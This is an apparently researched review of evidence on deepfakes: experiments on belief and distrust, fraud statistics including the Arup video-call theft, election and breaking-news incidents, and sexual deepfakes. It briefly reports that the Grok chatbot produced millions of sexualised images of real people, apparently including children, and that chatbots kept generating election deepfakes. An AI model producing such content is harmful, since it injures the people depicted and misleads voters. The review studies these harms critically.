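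Other comparisons between video and text have had mixed results. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters but may not beat plain text* describes an Irish experiment with fabricated stories about two leading politicians, and its results broadly agree with the American ones. But *Effects of Health related Deepfakes on Misperceptions* reports that deepfakes about cancer prevention created more false beliefs than the equivalent text. This may be because many voters already had opinions about Warren, whereas few people know enough about cancer research to notice an odd claim. In another experiment, with 2,085 participants, fake scandal videos damaged an innocent politician's reputation whether they were made with AI or ordinary editing, while text alone did not.

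Real footage taken out of context can be at least as deceptive as AI output. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 Americans false claims about either the disappearance of flight MH370 or the Russian invasion of Ukraine. The claims came as text, with AI-generated still images, or with real video from another context. For MH370, participants found the three formats equally credible. For Ukraine, they found the real video more credible than the text or the AI images. Watermarking AI output would not have flagged that video, because no AI system had made it.

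The Ukraine result also suggests that better generators might not always increase deception. In the MH370 case, real footage had no advantage over text, even though no video can be more realistic. An AI video that looked perfect might have no advantage there either.

Realism does seem to matter for still images. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025), Guo, Zhong and Hu asked 212 Americans to judge 40 headlines with pictures. Half the headlines were false and had Midjourney images, and half were true and had real photographs. Participants first rated how realistic each picture looked and how strongly it supported the headline, and later rated their belief in the headline from 0 to 10. For false headlines, each extra point of realism was associated with 0.36 points more belief, and each extra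 point of support with 0.29 points more.

Guo and colleagues infer that better image generators will make people more susceptible to misinformation. Their experiment is only suggestive, because they did not vary how realistic each picture was. A picture may look unrealistic because it shows an unlikely event, and people would doubt the headline for the same reason. A stronger test would pair the same headline with more and less realistic versions of the same picture. The evidence on corrections is clearer. After participants read that the false headlines were false, their average belief in them fell from 4.14 to 2.13, and it fell about as much for headlines with realistic images as for those with unrealistic ones.

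### Damage without belief

A fake can also hurt the person it depicts when most viewers doubt it. Hameleers, van der Meer, Tulin and Dobber tested this in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (*Communication Research*, 2026). In 2021 they surveyed more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week. Some participants watched a genuine political address. Others watched a deepfake of either Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters or Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch politician, attacking immigrants.

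*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) found that viewers rated deepfakes of politicians far less believable than genuine addresses, but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Opinions fell most among people who had supported the politician. In the United States, seeing the video twice increased the damage to the politician's reputation without making the video more believable. Most of the damage faded within a week.

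Petrova's headline somewhat overstates the evidence. Believability was low on average, so some participants probably believed the videos, and they could account for part of the drop. The fact-check results are better evidence that belief was not the only cause. Some participants read a point-by-point correction straight after the video. The correction made them believe the video even less but did not repair the politician's reputation. If the damage had come only from belief, the correction should have undone at least some of it.

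Another experiment in the same two countries, with 1,187 participants, supports this reading. Deepfakes with implausible content were less credible than plausible ones but did more damage to the politician they showed. But in the experiment with 2,085 participants, a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes removed it, so it is unclear how often a fake's effect on a reputation survives correction.

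As with sexual deepfakes, the harm can occur even when viewers don't believe the video is real, so a label that only identifies it as AI-generated may do little to prevent it. The damage in this experiment was temporary, but a few days would be long enough to matter if someone released the fake just before an election.

Repeated exposure may sometimes increase belief in a fake. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* (2025) describes a survey of 8,070 people in eight countries. Respondents who had already seen a viral deepfake of Kim Kardashian, in which she seemed to admit to manipulating people for money, were more likely to believe its claim. However, the researchers did not control who had already seen the video, so people inclined to believe such things about her may have been more likely to come across it or remember it.

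### How far the experiments apply outside the laboratory

Participants who are asked "real or AI?" learn that fakes are present, which probably makes them more suspicious than they would be at home. Detection experiments therefore tend to understate how often people accept fakes and overstate how often they reject genuine recordings. Overstating rejections could badly distort a comparison of deception and trust erosion. At Xue and colleagues' error rates, someone who saw 1,000 clips, 50 of them fake, would accept 19 fakes and reject 347 genuine clips. People probably don't doubt a third of the ordinary videos they scroll past. The rejection rates are better evidence of how poorly people distinguish genuine clips from fakes by looking than of how much they distrust what they see in daily life.

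Participants in experiments also have to judge each clip, so they probably inspect it more closely than they would on a phone and should be harder to fool. Guo and colleagues found some evidence of this. Average belief in the false headlines was 4.14 among people who had rated the pictures first and 4.41 in a separate group who had not, with almost no difference for true headlines. But forced attention can also exaggerate a fake's total effect, because many people outside the laboratory would scroll past it without taking in the message.

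Much of the persuasion research used old fakes. Barari and colleagues made theirs in or before 2020, and the deepfakes of Pelosi and Buma used voice actors and had small visual glitches. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) used 2023 tools to replace the presenter's face or voice in an educational video about viruses, and the resulting flaws made viewers find the message less credible. Experiments with older fakes therefore probably understate how believable current ones are, and may also understate the advantage of video over text. Viewers in the 2026 study still learned about as much from the altered versions as from the original, which is another sign that people can absorb a message from a video they find less credible.

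Most experiments also leave out who shared the clip and how other people reacted, which could bias the results in either direction. A clip from an unknown account might be less convincing on a real platform than in a university survey, but approval from other people can make it more convincing. Hameleers, van der Meer and Vliegenthart (2025), in *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?*, tested real footage that they had edited or presented out of context. The footage was no more credible than text, but it could mislead people when other users endorsed it. None of these experiments tested a fake with the kind of official backing that the wolf picture had.

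## Where has belief in fakes done measurable damage?

Experiments can show that people believe fakes, but not how much harm follows. The evidence on harm comes from complaint statistics, counts of advertisements, incident reports and surveys of victims. Few of these sources were designed to measure direct deception by synthetic media, so most of the figures cover something broader or narrower. Fraud is the easiest harm to start with because victims usually know how much they lost.

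### Fraud

The main official figure comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime. Its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million. That is about 4 percent of the $20.9 billion in reported losses from all online crime, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026).

The $893 million covers more than deepfakes, because the FBI applies the "AI related" tag to any complaint that refers to artificial intelligence. The total includes scams in which a chatbot wrote the messages. By that definition it would also include a victim who put money into a worthless "AI trading" scheme, even if the scammers used no AI. But the tag misses victims who never realised that a voice or video was synthetic. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't know how far AI was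 involved. In 2025 it contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 percent of them did not know they were being scammed.

The breakdown of the figure is also incomplete. IC3 assigns each complaint one crime type, but the types in its AI table add up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million.

The losses that most clearly involve synthetic media are much smaller. People reported losing just over $5 million to AI-related "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Businesses reported losing $30 million to AI-related business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. The $30 million includes losses from emails written by chatbots.

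The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has a larger database but no figure for AI scams. Its statement to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), lists 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses for 2025, including $3.5 billion from impostor scams. The FBI contributes complaints to this database, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice. The FTC's October report on older adults has no data on AI scams either. Novak writes in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (2026) that only anecdotes about them exist so far.

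People aged 60 and over reported losing $3 billion to fraud in 2025. Most victims never complain to anyone, so the true figure must be higher, and the FTC thinks it is between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion.

Larger figures for AI fraud are usually extrapolations. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, puts the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That appears to be the FBI's figure of $893 million multiplied by 7.1, the group's estimate of the ratio between the true cost of all online crime and the losses victims reported to the FBI. The calculation assumes that victims of AI scams are as likely to complain as victims of other online crime, and the result has all the problems of the "AI related" tag.

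Companies that sell advice or security products have published bigger numbers. In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte forecast that generative AI could push US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027. It started from $12.3 billion for 2023, close to the $12.5 billion that people reported to the FBI that year for all online crime. The forecast therefore looks more like a guess about fraud in general than an estimate of the losses AI causes.

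### The Arup transfer

The best-documented large loss occurred in January 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's UK-based chief financial officer. It asked for help with a secret transaction, and the employee suspected phishing.

The criminals then invited the employee to a video conference, where the other participants looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several other colleagues. Hong Kong police later said that everyone except the employee was a deepfake, made by the criminals from publicly available recordings. The fake colleagues hardly interacted with the employee. They asked the employee for a short self-introduction, gave instructions and ended the call abruptly.

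The employee then received further instructions by message and made 15 transfers, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million), to five Hong Kong bank accounts. About a week after the first contact, the employee checked with head office and discovered the fraud. Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim.

The deepfake probably mattered in this case, because the employee had doubted the written message until the call. But criminals have stolen similar sums without synthetic media. In early 2016 the Austrian aircraft parts maker FACC disclosed that it had lost about €50 million to emails that appeared to come from its chief executive.

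The Arup case also shows how much a single fraud can change the annual totals. The loss was equal to about 85 percent of all the AI-related business email compromise losses that IC3 recorded for 2025, so adding one case of that size would have nearly doubled the total.

### How much fraud would have happened without AI?

Comparing trends in different crimes gives a rough idea of the damage. The table shows losses reported to IC3, in millions of dollars. The FBI did not publish a comparable AI figure for earlier years.

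| Crime type | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | AI-related losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,570 | 6,571 | 8,649 | 632 (7.3%) |
| Business email compromise | 2,947 | 2,770 | 3,047 | 30 (1.0%) |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 653 | 672 | 929 | 19 (2.0%) |
| Government impersonation | 394 | 406 | 798 | 7 (0.9%) |
| Employment fraud | 70 | 264 | 363 | 13 (3.5%) |

Losses from business email compromise rose by only 3 percent in two years, when they should have jumped if cloned voices and faces had transformed fraud against companies. Companies may have improved their defences in that time, which would hide some of the effect of AI, but the figures show no sign of a wave of cases like Arup's.

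Investment fraud losses grew quickly, by about $2.1 billion from 2024 to 2025. Even if all AI-related losses were new and due entirely to AI, they would explain less than a third of that growth. Losses to government impersonation almost doubled. That increase may have come from criminals posing as officials with cloned voices that victims didn't detect, or from more scam calls made without AI. The data cannot distinguish between the two because hardly any of those victims mentioned AI.

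Fraud was also growing fast before convincing voice cloning became cheap. Losses reported to the FTC rose from over $6 billion in 2021 to nearly $9 billion in 2022, a faster rate of growth than from 2024 to 2025. Most of the reported losses would therefore probably have happened anyway. AI most plausibly adds to them by convincing sceptical victims, as at Arup, and by letting each criminal handle more victims at once. A good estimate of the extra loss would need to compare how often the same scam succeeds with and without AI, which neither agency has done.

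How scammers reach their victims also matters for policy. The FTC found that scams that began on social media cost people over $2 billion in the 2025 financial year, more than scams from any other channel. Some of these scams start with a deepfake advertisement. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) cites a *New York Times* finding that, over seven years, Meta ran more than 150,000 fraudulent political advertisements that used deepfakes and other misleading content. But among older adults, the typical loss was much higher when the scam began with a phone call, where no platform can show the victim a label.

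### Elections

Fakes did not deceive voters on a large scale in the many national elections of 2024, according to The American Prospect (2026), although officials and technology companies had feared they would. Even the best-known American case, a robocall that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary, had little impact.

Later counts supported this view. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, reviewed every case in a database kept by the magazine *WIRED* and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Openly synthetic campaign material was common in 2024. In Indonesia, the Golkar party posted a video in which the former dictator Suharto endorsed its candidates, according to NPR (2024). Suharto had died in 2008, so the video could hardly have fooled anyone about who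 was speaking. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. This fits with the experiments in which a written scandal fooled as many people as a deepfake video.

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, identified 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election and 11 in the French and European Union elections combined. According to VICE, the institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected the European elections it studied. Meta said AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year.

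All these counts include only fakes that someone noticed, so they miss the most convincing ones and those that circulated in private chats. They also reflect the technology of 2024. But a fake that changed an election would probably have had to reach many people, and it would be surprising if nobody had noticed it.

The strongest candidate for a deepfake that changed an election result is a fake audio recording from Slovakia in 2023. It appeared two days before the parliamentary election, and in it the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost by about five percentage points. The timing makes the recording a plausible cause, but nobody measured how many voters heard it, believed it and changed their vote because of it.

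Ireland's presidential election in October 2025 was a clearer test of timing. Days before the vote, a deepfake news bulletin showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, announcing her withdrawal. Experts had warned for years about this sort of fake, which was plausible, easy to understand and released when there was little time to correct it. Connolly won with about 63 percent of first-preference votes. The fake may have kept some of her supporters at home, but too few to change the result.

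Synthetic campaign material had become common by the November 2026 US midterms. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had identified 33 ads made or enhanced with AI. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164 in early September, with spending of just under $80 million. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reported 220 ads in October and spending of more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle.

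Neither the number of AI advertisements the Wesleyan Media Project has found nor the money behind them measures deception. Its researchers look for news reports about AI advertisements, AI disclaimers and visible signs of AI. This method works best on advertisements that are labelled, controversial or badly made. It is most likely to miss unlabelled fakes that look real, which are also the most likely to deceive. Many of the advertisements it does find were never meant to pass as recordings. The project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* found that 48 percent of the first 33 carried a disclaimer.

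Citizens for Sanity posted six advertisements mocking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, and some showed a lifelike Talarico at events that never happened, according to PolitiFact. He was among the most deepfaked candidates of the election, and he won. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that after their party's heavy losses, Republican strategists still think campaigns are learning how to use AI.

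Talarico won, but the deepfakes may still have reduced his margin. Republicans did badly across the country that year, which could have hidden a small effect. Measuring any effect would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see the advertisements. The advertisements may even have helped him, since FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* points to growing evidence that such advertising can backfire on the campaign that uses it.

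The spread of these tools is easier to document than their effects. From February to August 2026, the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, tested whether popular chatbots would help or hinder election disinformation. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but that most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even ones they had made themselves. Voters who use a chatbot to check a suspicious clip may therefore get bad advice, but the finding doesn't show how often this happens.

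Little evidence so far suggests that belief in deepfakes has decided a national election. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, says in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that deception is not the main harm from AI media and that he worries more about people dismissing real evidence as fake.

### Breaking news, markets and conflict

Fakes about sudden events don't last nearly as long, but they can reach people who have to act before anyone has checked them. On the morning of 22 May 2023, Twitter users shared an apparently AI-generated picture of black smoke rising beside the Pentagon. They included a verified account called "Bloomberg Feed" that had no connection to the news agency. CNN reported that the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 80 points between 10:06 and 10:10 and had fully recovered by 10:13. At 10:27, 14 minutes after the recovery,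 the local fire department said there had been no explosion.

Share prices fell by roughly a quarter of one percent. They often move that much for no clear reason, but the timing makes the picture the most likely cause. A text-only hoax ten years earlier did more damage. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow fell by about 1 percent before recovering within minutes. Traders seem to have responded more strongly to this post from a trusted source than to the picture from a doubtful one.

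Fakes reach larger audiences during wars. During the India-Pakistan fighting in May 2025, a deepfake showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. The investigative group Bellingcat found that the video had about 700,000 views on X before a warning note appeared and several Indian news outlets had repeated it. Bellingcat published its debunking the next day. A month later, during the Israel-Iran war, BBC Verify found that the three most-viewed fake videos had more than 100 million views combined. These view counts include people who laughed at a video or scrolled past it, and neither investigation established that a fake had changed a military decision.

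The best evidence of practical harm comes from smaller incidents, such as the wolf search in Daejeon and the stopped trains in Lancaster, because it is clear who responded to the fake and what they did. They also suggest why most breaking-news fakes do limited damage. Someone can usually check the Pentagon or the bridge in person, whereas the Arup employee had reason not to discuss a supposedly secret transaction.

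These incidents are weak evidence of how often such harm occurs. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed many of them in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, including misleading pictures that spread from an image generator in Google Earth before Google withdrew the tool. They warn that case reports cannot show how common misuse is. Fact-checkers choose fakes that are spreading, and newspapers choose those that caused trouble, so the record omits harmless and undiscovered fakes.

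### Sexual deepfakes

Far more people say they have been targeted with sexual deepfakes than appear in the FBI's AI fraud complaints. In February 2026 UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, published an estimate, based on a survey of children in 11 countries, that at least 1.2 million children there had had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the previous year. In some of the countries this amounted to one child in 25.

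The best comparative figure for adults is older and comes from *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024). Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2 percent said they had been victims. Surveys like these miss people who don't know such images of them exist, and shame probably keeps others from answering honestly. Some respondents may also have counted images edited without AI.

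The tools have become much easier to use since that survey. Around New Year 2026, users of X asked its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised ones in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, and the researchers did not establish how many showed real people without their consent. But Wu and colleagues note that Canada's privacy commissioner later found that Grok's sexual deepfakes had violated consent.

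The harm from fake sexual images made without consent fits neither direct deception nor ambient trust erosion. If the Arup employee had known that the people on the call were fake, the company would have kept its money. By contrast, a girl whose classmates pass around a fake nude picture of her may suffer badly even if they all know it is fake. The injury comes from the sexual use of her likeness without her consent, and it doesn't depend on anyone doubting genuine recordings.

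Deception can add to the harm a fake picture does to the person it shows. An employer or relative may believe the picture is real, and a blackmailer may rely on the victim's fear that they will. Telling viewers the picture is fake addresses only this added harm.

Comparing harms in dollars would leave out most of the damage that sexual deepfakes do. Extortion and harassment/stalking together make up 19 percent of the AI-related complaints that IC3 sorted by crime type, but only about 0.5 percent of the losses. Not all of these complaints involve sexual images.

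The table compares the domains. The last column matters because a platform can label or remove public posts, but usually cannot do this with a phone call or a private meeting.

| Domain | Size of harm | Quality of evidence | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud against companies | $25.6 million at Arup; $30 million in AI-related US complaints for 2025 | Strong for Arup, weak for the total | Private: email, messages and video calls |
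| Fraud against families by imitating a relative | Just over $5 million in AI-related US complaints for 2025 | Weak, since many victims never report it or never learn that a voice was cloned | Private: mostly phone calls |
| Investment fraud | $632 million in AI-related US complaints for 2025 | Weak, since the figure includes chatbots and any other mention of AI | Often public at first, then private |
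| Elections | No measured change in a national result | Fair on the number of fakes, weak on votes | Mostly public |
| Breaking news, markets and conflict | Minutes of market disruption; a misdirected search; 32 delayed trains | Strong for some incidents, very weak on frequency | Mostly public |
| Sexual deepfakes | At least 1.2 million children in 11 countries in a year; 2.2 percent of adults in an older survey | Fair, since the figures rely on victims' own reports | Both public platforms and private chats |

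## Does exposure to fakes make people distrust genuine material?

Unlike fraud victims, who can usually say how much they lost, people who wrongly doubt a genuine video may never learn they were wrong. Researchers therefore look for trust erosion with experiments and surveys, which have measured three outcomes: whether people believe specific genuine items, how much they trust a speaker, an outlet or the news in general, and how worried they say they are. Someone who worries a lot about deepfakes may still believe what they see on the evening news.

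### The first experiments

In one of the first experiments on political deepfakes, published in 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain a video in which Barack Obama seems to call Donald Trump an insulting name. A third saw the full public-service film, which ends by revealing that an actor is impersonating Obama. The rest saw only the first 26 seconds or a 4-second clip of the insult. When asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name, about 15 percent of the 4-second group and 16 percent of the 26-second group said yes, no more than the 17 percent of those who saw the reveal. But 35 and 37 percent said they didn't know, compared with 28 percent of those who saw the reveal. People who said they didn't know also reported less trust in news on social media, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier trust.

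Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment is only weak evidence that deepfakes reduce trust in news. It randomly assigned which video people watched but not how uncertain they felt, so something else could have made some people both unsure and distrustful. The estimated loss of trust through uncertainty was also tiny, at 0.015 points on a four-point scale. The rest of the video's estimated effect was a slight increase in trust, which left the groups about 0.01 points apart, too little to distinguish from zero. Since nobody in the experiment watched a genuine recording, it could not test whether people had started to disbelieve real ones.

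Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested this in two online experiments in 2020, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. In the first, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version. A random half of each group also saw a message above the video warning that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said.

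The second experiment, with 1,925 participants, used real footage from 2002 of Mitt Romney promising to protect abortion rights. The analysis covered only people who knew Romney was a Republican and so might find the promise surprising. The table shows how participants responded to the statement that the video was a deepfake.

| Video | Warning shown? | Disagreed (%) | Neither (%) | Agreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
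| Deepfake of the actor | No | 43.7 | 32.1 | 24.2 |
| Deepfake of the actor | Yes | 25.7 | 38.9 | 35.4 |
| Real footage of Romney | No | 29.9 | 45.9 | 24.2 |
| Real footage of Romney | Yes | 24.8 | 40.6 | 34.6 |

The warning made about one viewer in ten switch to calling the video fake, whether it was fake or not. In the first experiment, it raised suspicion of the real recording by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale and suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points, and the gap between these increases could be due to chance. The warning therefore made viewers more likely to call a video fake without making them better at telling real from fake. It also caused a 14-percentage-point drop in the share of people who said Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion.

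These effects are probably larger than those of ordinary news coverage. Viewers may reasonably take a warning directly above a video as a hint about that video, even though the text doesn't say so. Most people instead hear about deepfakes from the news, often long before they watch a politician speak. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge this difference and did not test how quickly the effect fades. They also note that people may hear many such warnings, which could make the real effect larger.

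### Doubt about genuine videos and photographs

People learn about fakes by seeing them as well as from warnings, and many now see AI videos in the same feeds as real ones. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects belief in the real ones. They showed 100 participants either AI-generated videos, clearly disclosed as such, or videos made by people. Both groups then watched videos made by people. The group that had started with AI videos doubted the later ones more and was less confident in its judgments. Disclosure did not prevent this effect. Even if nobody has deceived her, someone who has just watched several AI videos has a reason to expect another.

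With so few participants, the size of the effect is uncertain, and a larger study found no clear spread of doubt. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) showed 2,000 Americans video-call-style clips of people telling true or false stories about someone they knew. Some clips were unaltered. In others, Microsoft Teams had smoothed the speaker's skin and replaced the background, or had turned the speaker into an animated avatar. In one half of the study, each participant saw only one kind of clip, and in the other half, each saw a mix.

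People who saw the mixture did not become significantly more suspicious of the unaltered speakers. They rated those speakers at 0.50 on a trust scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 among people who saw only unaltered clips. Both groups judged unaltered speakers to be telling the truth about 60 percent of the time. The result may differ from that of Wolf and colleagues because a realistic AI video gives viewers reason to think they have missed other fakes, while an avatar is obviously artificial and does not.

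Suspicion of real photographs seems to be common even without a warning or an AI video beforehand. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,870 British adults read a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. The article appeared with either the original news agency photograph or a close AI copy. When the real photograph had no credit, 47 percent said it was AI-generated. A credit naming the agency and photographer reduced this only to 43 percent. Participants were no more suspicious of the unlabelled AI copy than of the uncredited real photograph, with 46 percent saying the copy was AI-generated.

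These figures suggest that readers had little idea where the photograph came from, and that many were willing to suspect AI once someone raised the possibility. They don't show that nearly half of readers had doubted the photograph while reading, because the researchers asked about it afterwards and accepted only "yes" or "no". Anyone who had barely noticed the picture had to guess, and guessing would produce a figure close to 50 percent.

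Suspicion can also change how people watch. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) found that viewers' eye movements varied with whether they judged a video to be real, but not with whether it was real. The suggested explanation is that suspicious viewers search for anomalies that would confirm their suspicion. The people who inspected the coffee and the date in Netanyahu's café video seem to have done the same. Alternatively, viewers may become suspicious because they happen to look at odd details.

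### Warnings and training

If people doubt genuine material because they know too little about fakes, better information might help. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues tested this on 897 Canadians in November 2023 in *Echoes of Doubt* (2025). One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a false news story that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. A second group watched a similar video about making art with the same tools, and a third watched nothing. All three groups then saw eight illustrated headlines, four genuine and four made by the researchers with AI, and judged whether the events in them had happened.

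People who had watched the disinformation video had 1.16 times the odds of calling a headline false compared with people who had watched nothing. For someone who would otherwise call half of all headlines false, that would raise the share to about 54 percent. The increase applied to genuine and fake headlines alike, and discernment did not improve (d′ was 0.14, compared with 0.12 without a video). The evidence for this small shift is mixed, because a separate comparison of response bias across the three groups found no significant difference. If the shift is real, someone who reads 1,000 headlines, 20 of them fake, would reject about one more fake headline and about 39 more genuine ones.

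Warnings about misinformation in general have similar side effects. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw social media posts containing fact-checks, tips on spotting false news or news coverage of misinformation, and then rated true and false claims. In the United States and Poland, most of these posts reduced belief in both the false claims and the true ones. Versions the researchers designed to avoid this side effect did no better. The effects in Hong Kong were not significant.

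Such interventions may be least useful to people who have not seen the misinformation. *From emergence to amplification* describes experiments in which the harm from showing the interventions to such people outweighed the benefit of correcting false beliefs. This matters for public campaigns about deepfakes because they also reach people who rarely see deepfakes.

Psychologists have also tried "inoculation", which exposes people to weakened examples of manipulation so that they recognise it later. A well-known version is *Bad News*, an online game about how misinformation works. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports a reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, which found that in all but two cases the game made players more inclined to call headlines false without making them better at telling true from false. In the largest sample, which had about 14,000 players and no control group,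 players became slightly better at telling true from false (by 0.17 standard deviations), but their inclination to call headlines false grew more than twice as much (by 0.40).

Other evidence is more favourable. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites a newer meta-analysis in which inoculation improved discernment overall. It also warns that some of the added scepticism could be an artefact of study design, such as the mix of true and false items. However, people who recognise manipulation in a test may not do so while scrolling. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* and found little benefit.

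A warning alone probably does little to help viewers tell real recordings from fake ones, because it leads them to expect more fakes without giving them a better way to inspect a recording. The text used by Ternovski and colleagues and the video used by Tulin and colleagues contained no advice on identifying fakes. The intelligence analysts in Kamali and colleagues' small experiment received such advice and improved mostly on real images. This kind of advice will become outdated if generators stop making the mistakes it describes.

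### Trust in speakers, outlets and the news

People can lose trust in someone without thinking that anything they said was false. In the experiments on video calls, participants who saw a mixture of clips gave speakers who appeared as avatars an average trust rating of 0.42, compared with 0.50 for unaltered speakers. When everyone appeared as an avatar, the rating fell only to 0.49. Yet participants judged avatars to be truthful about as often as other speakers and were no worse at detecting lies, though they felt less confident about their judgments.

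This result is useful because it separates trust from belief, but it is only indirect evidence about deepfakes. The software changed the speakers' appearance but not their words, and participants knew nothing about the speakers. The lower ratings could reflect a dislike of cartoon faces in what looks like a work meeting. Navajas Fernández and colleagues also measured trust in individual speakers, which may have little to do with trust in news.

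The newspaper experiment by Adena and colleagues is closer to a real news setting. After reading the article, participants could sign up for the outlet's newsletter. Those who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, and they rated the outlet as less accurate and trustworthy. This was true even among people who had seen the real photograph. If the mistaken belief caused the gap, suspicion of a genuine picture reduced sign-ups by nearly 5 points overall (47 percent of readers times 10 points), from a rate of 36.5 percent.

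But the researchers did not randomly assign whether people believed the picture was real, and they asked about it only after people had chosen whether to sign up. Readers who disliked the article or already distrusted the outlet may have been more willing to say that its picture was fake. The researchers did randomly assign whether people saw the photograph or the AI copy, and whether it carried a credit or label. This hardly changed sign-ups, which ranged from 36.5 to 39.3 percent across the groups.

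To try to isolate the effect of belief, Adena and colleagues used a randomly assigned AI label that made people more likely to recognise the AI image. They estimated that believing the image was AI-generated lowered ratings of the outlet's quality, but their estimate for sign-ups was too imprecise to be useful. The method works only if the label affected ratings solely by changing beliefs about the image, which is doubtful because one participant took the label to mean that AI had written the whole article. The analysis also relies on people who correctly recognised an AI image, so it is weak evidence that an outlet suffers when readers wrongly suspect a real one.

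Trust in institutions seems harder to change with a brief message than belief in individual claims. Most of the interventions that Hoes and colleagues tested had no significant effect on trust in journalists, traditional media, social media or scientists, even where they reduced belief in true claims. People may become warier of individual claims without changing their opinion of the press. Lower trust also need not lead people to use an outlet less. Adena and colleagues cite a field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in which drawing attention to AI misinformation increased readers' engagement.

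### Stated worry

People often report much more worry than their judgments of specific items suggest. When Tulin and colleagues asked participants about the disinformation video, most said it had scared them and that they no longer knew "what to believe". Yet the video changed their judgments of headlines by only a few percentage points. Measuring only worry would have made the effect look far larger.

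Doubts about whether videos are real can also extend to the people discussing them. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) analysed comments from users of Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-generated video. Some users suspected that other commenters were bots, partly because the conversations under the videos made little sense. The comments show that some people have these doubts, but not how many. Sora users also had unusually good reason to expect AI content, and some of the comments calling others bots may have been jokes.

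Familiarity with AI does not necessarily increase doubt. In Tulin and colleagues' experiment, the odds of calling headlines false were 1.33 times as high among people unfamiliar with generative AI as among people already familiar with it. This difference was larger than the effect of the disinformation video. It is only a correlation, and unfamiliar participants may also have differed in age, education or interest in news. But the result makes it less likely that people simply become more distrustful as they learn more about AI.

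### Can trends in trust show the damage?

Trust in news has been low and falling in many countries, including Britain, since 2015, according to Adena and colleagues, who cite the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. Synthetic media could have made the decline worse but cannot have started it, because it began about two years before the first deepfakes appeared and about seven years before easy-to-use AI image generators did.

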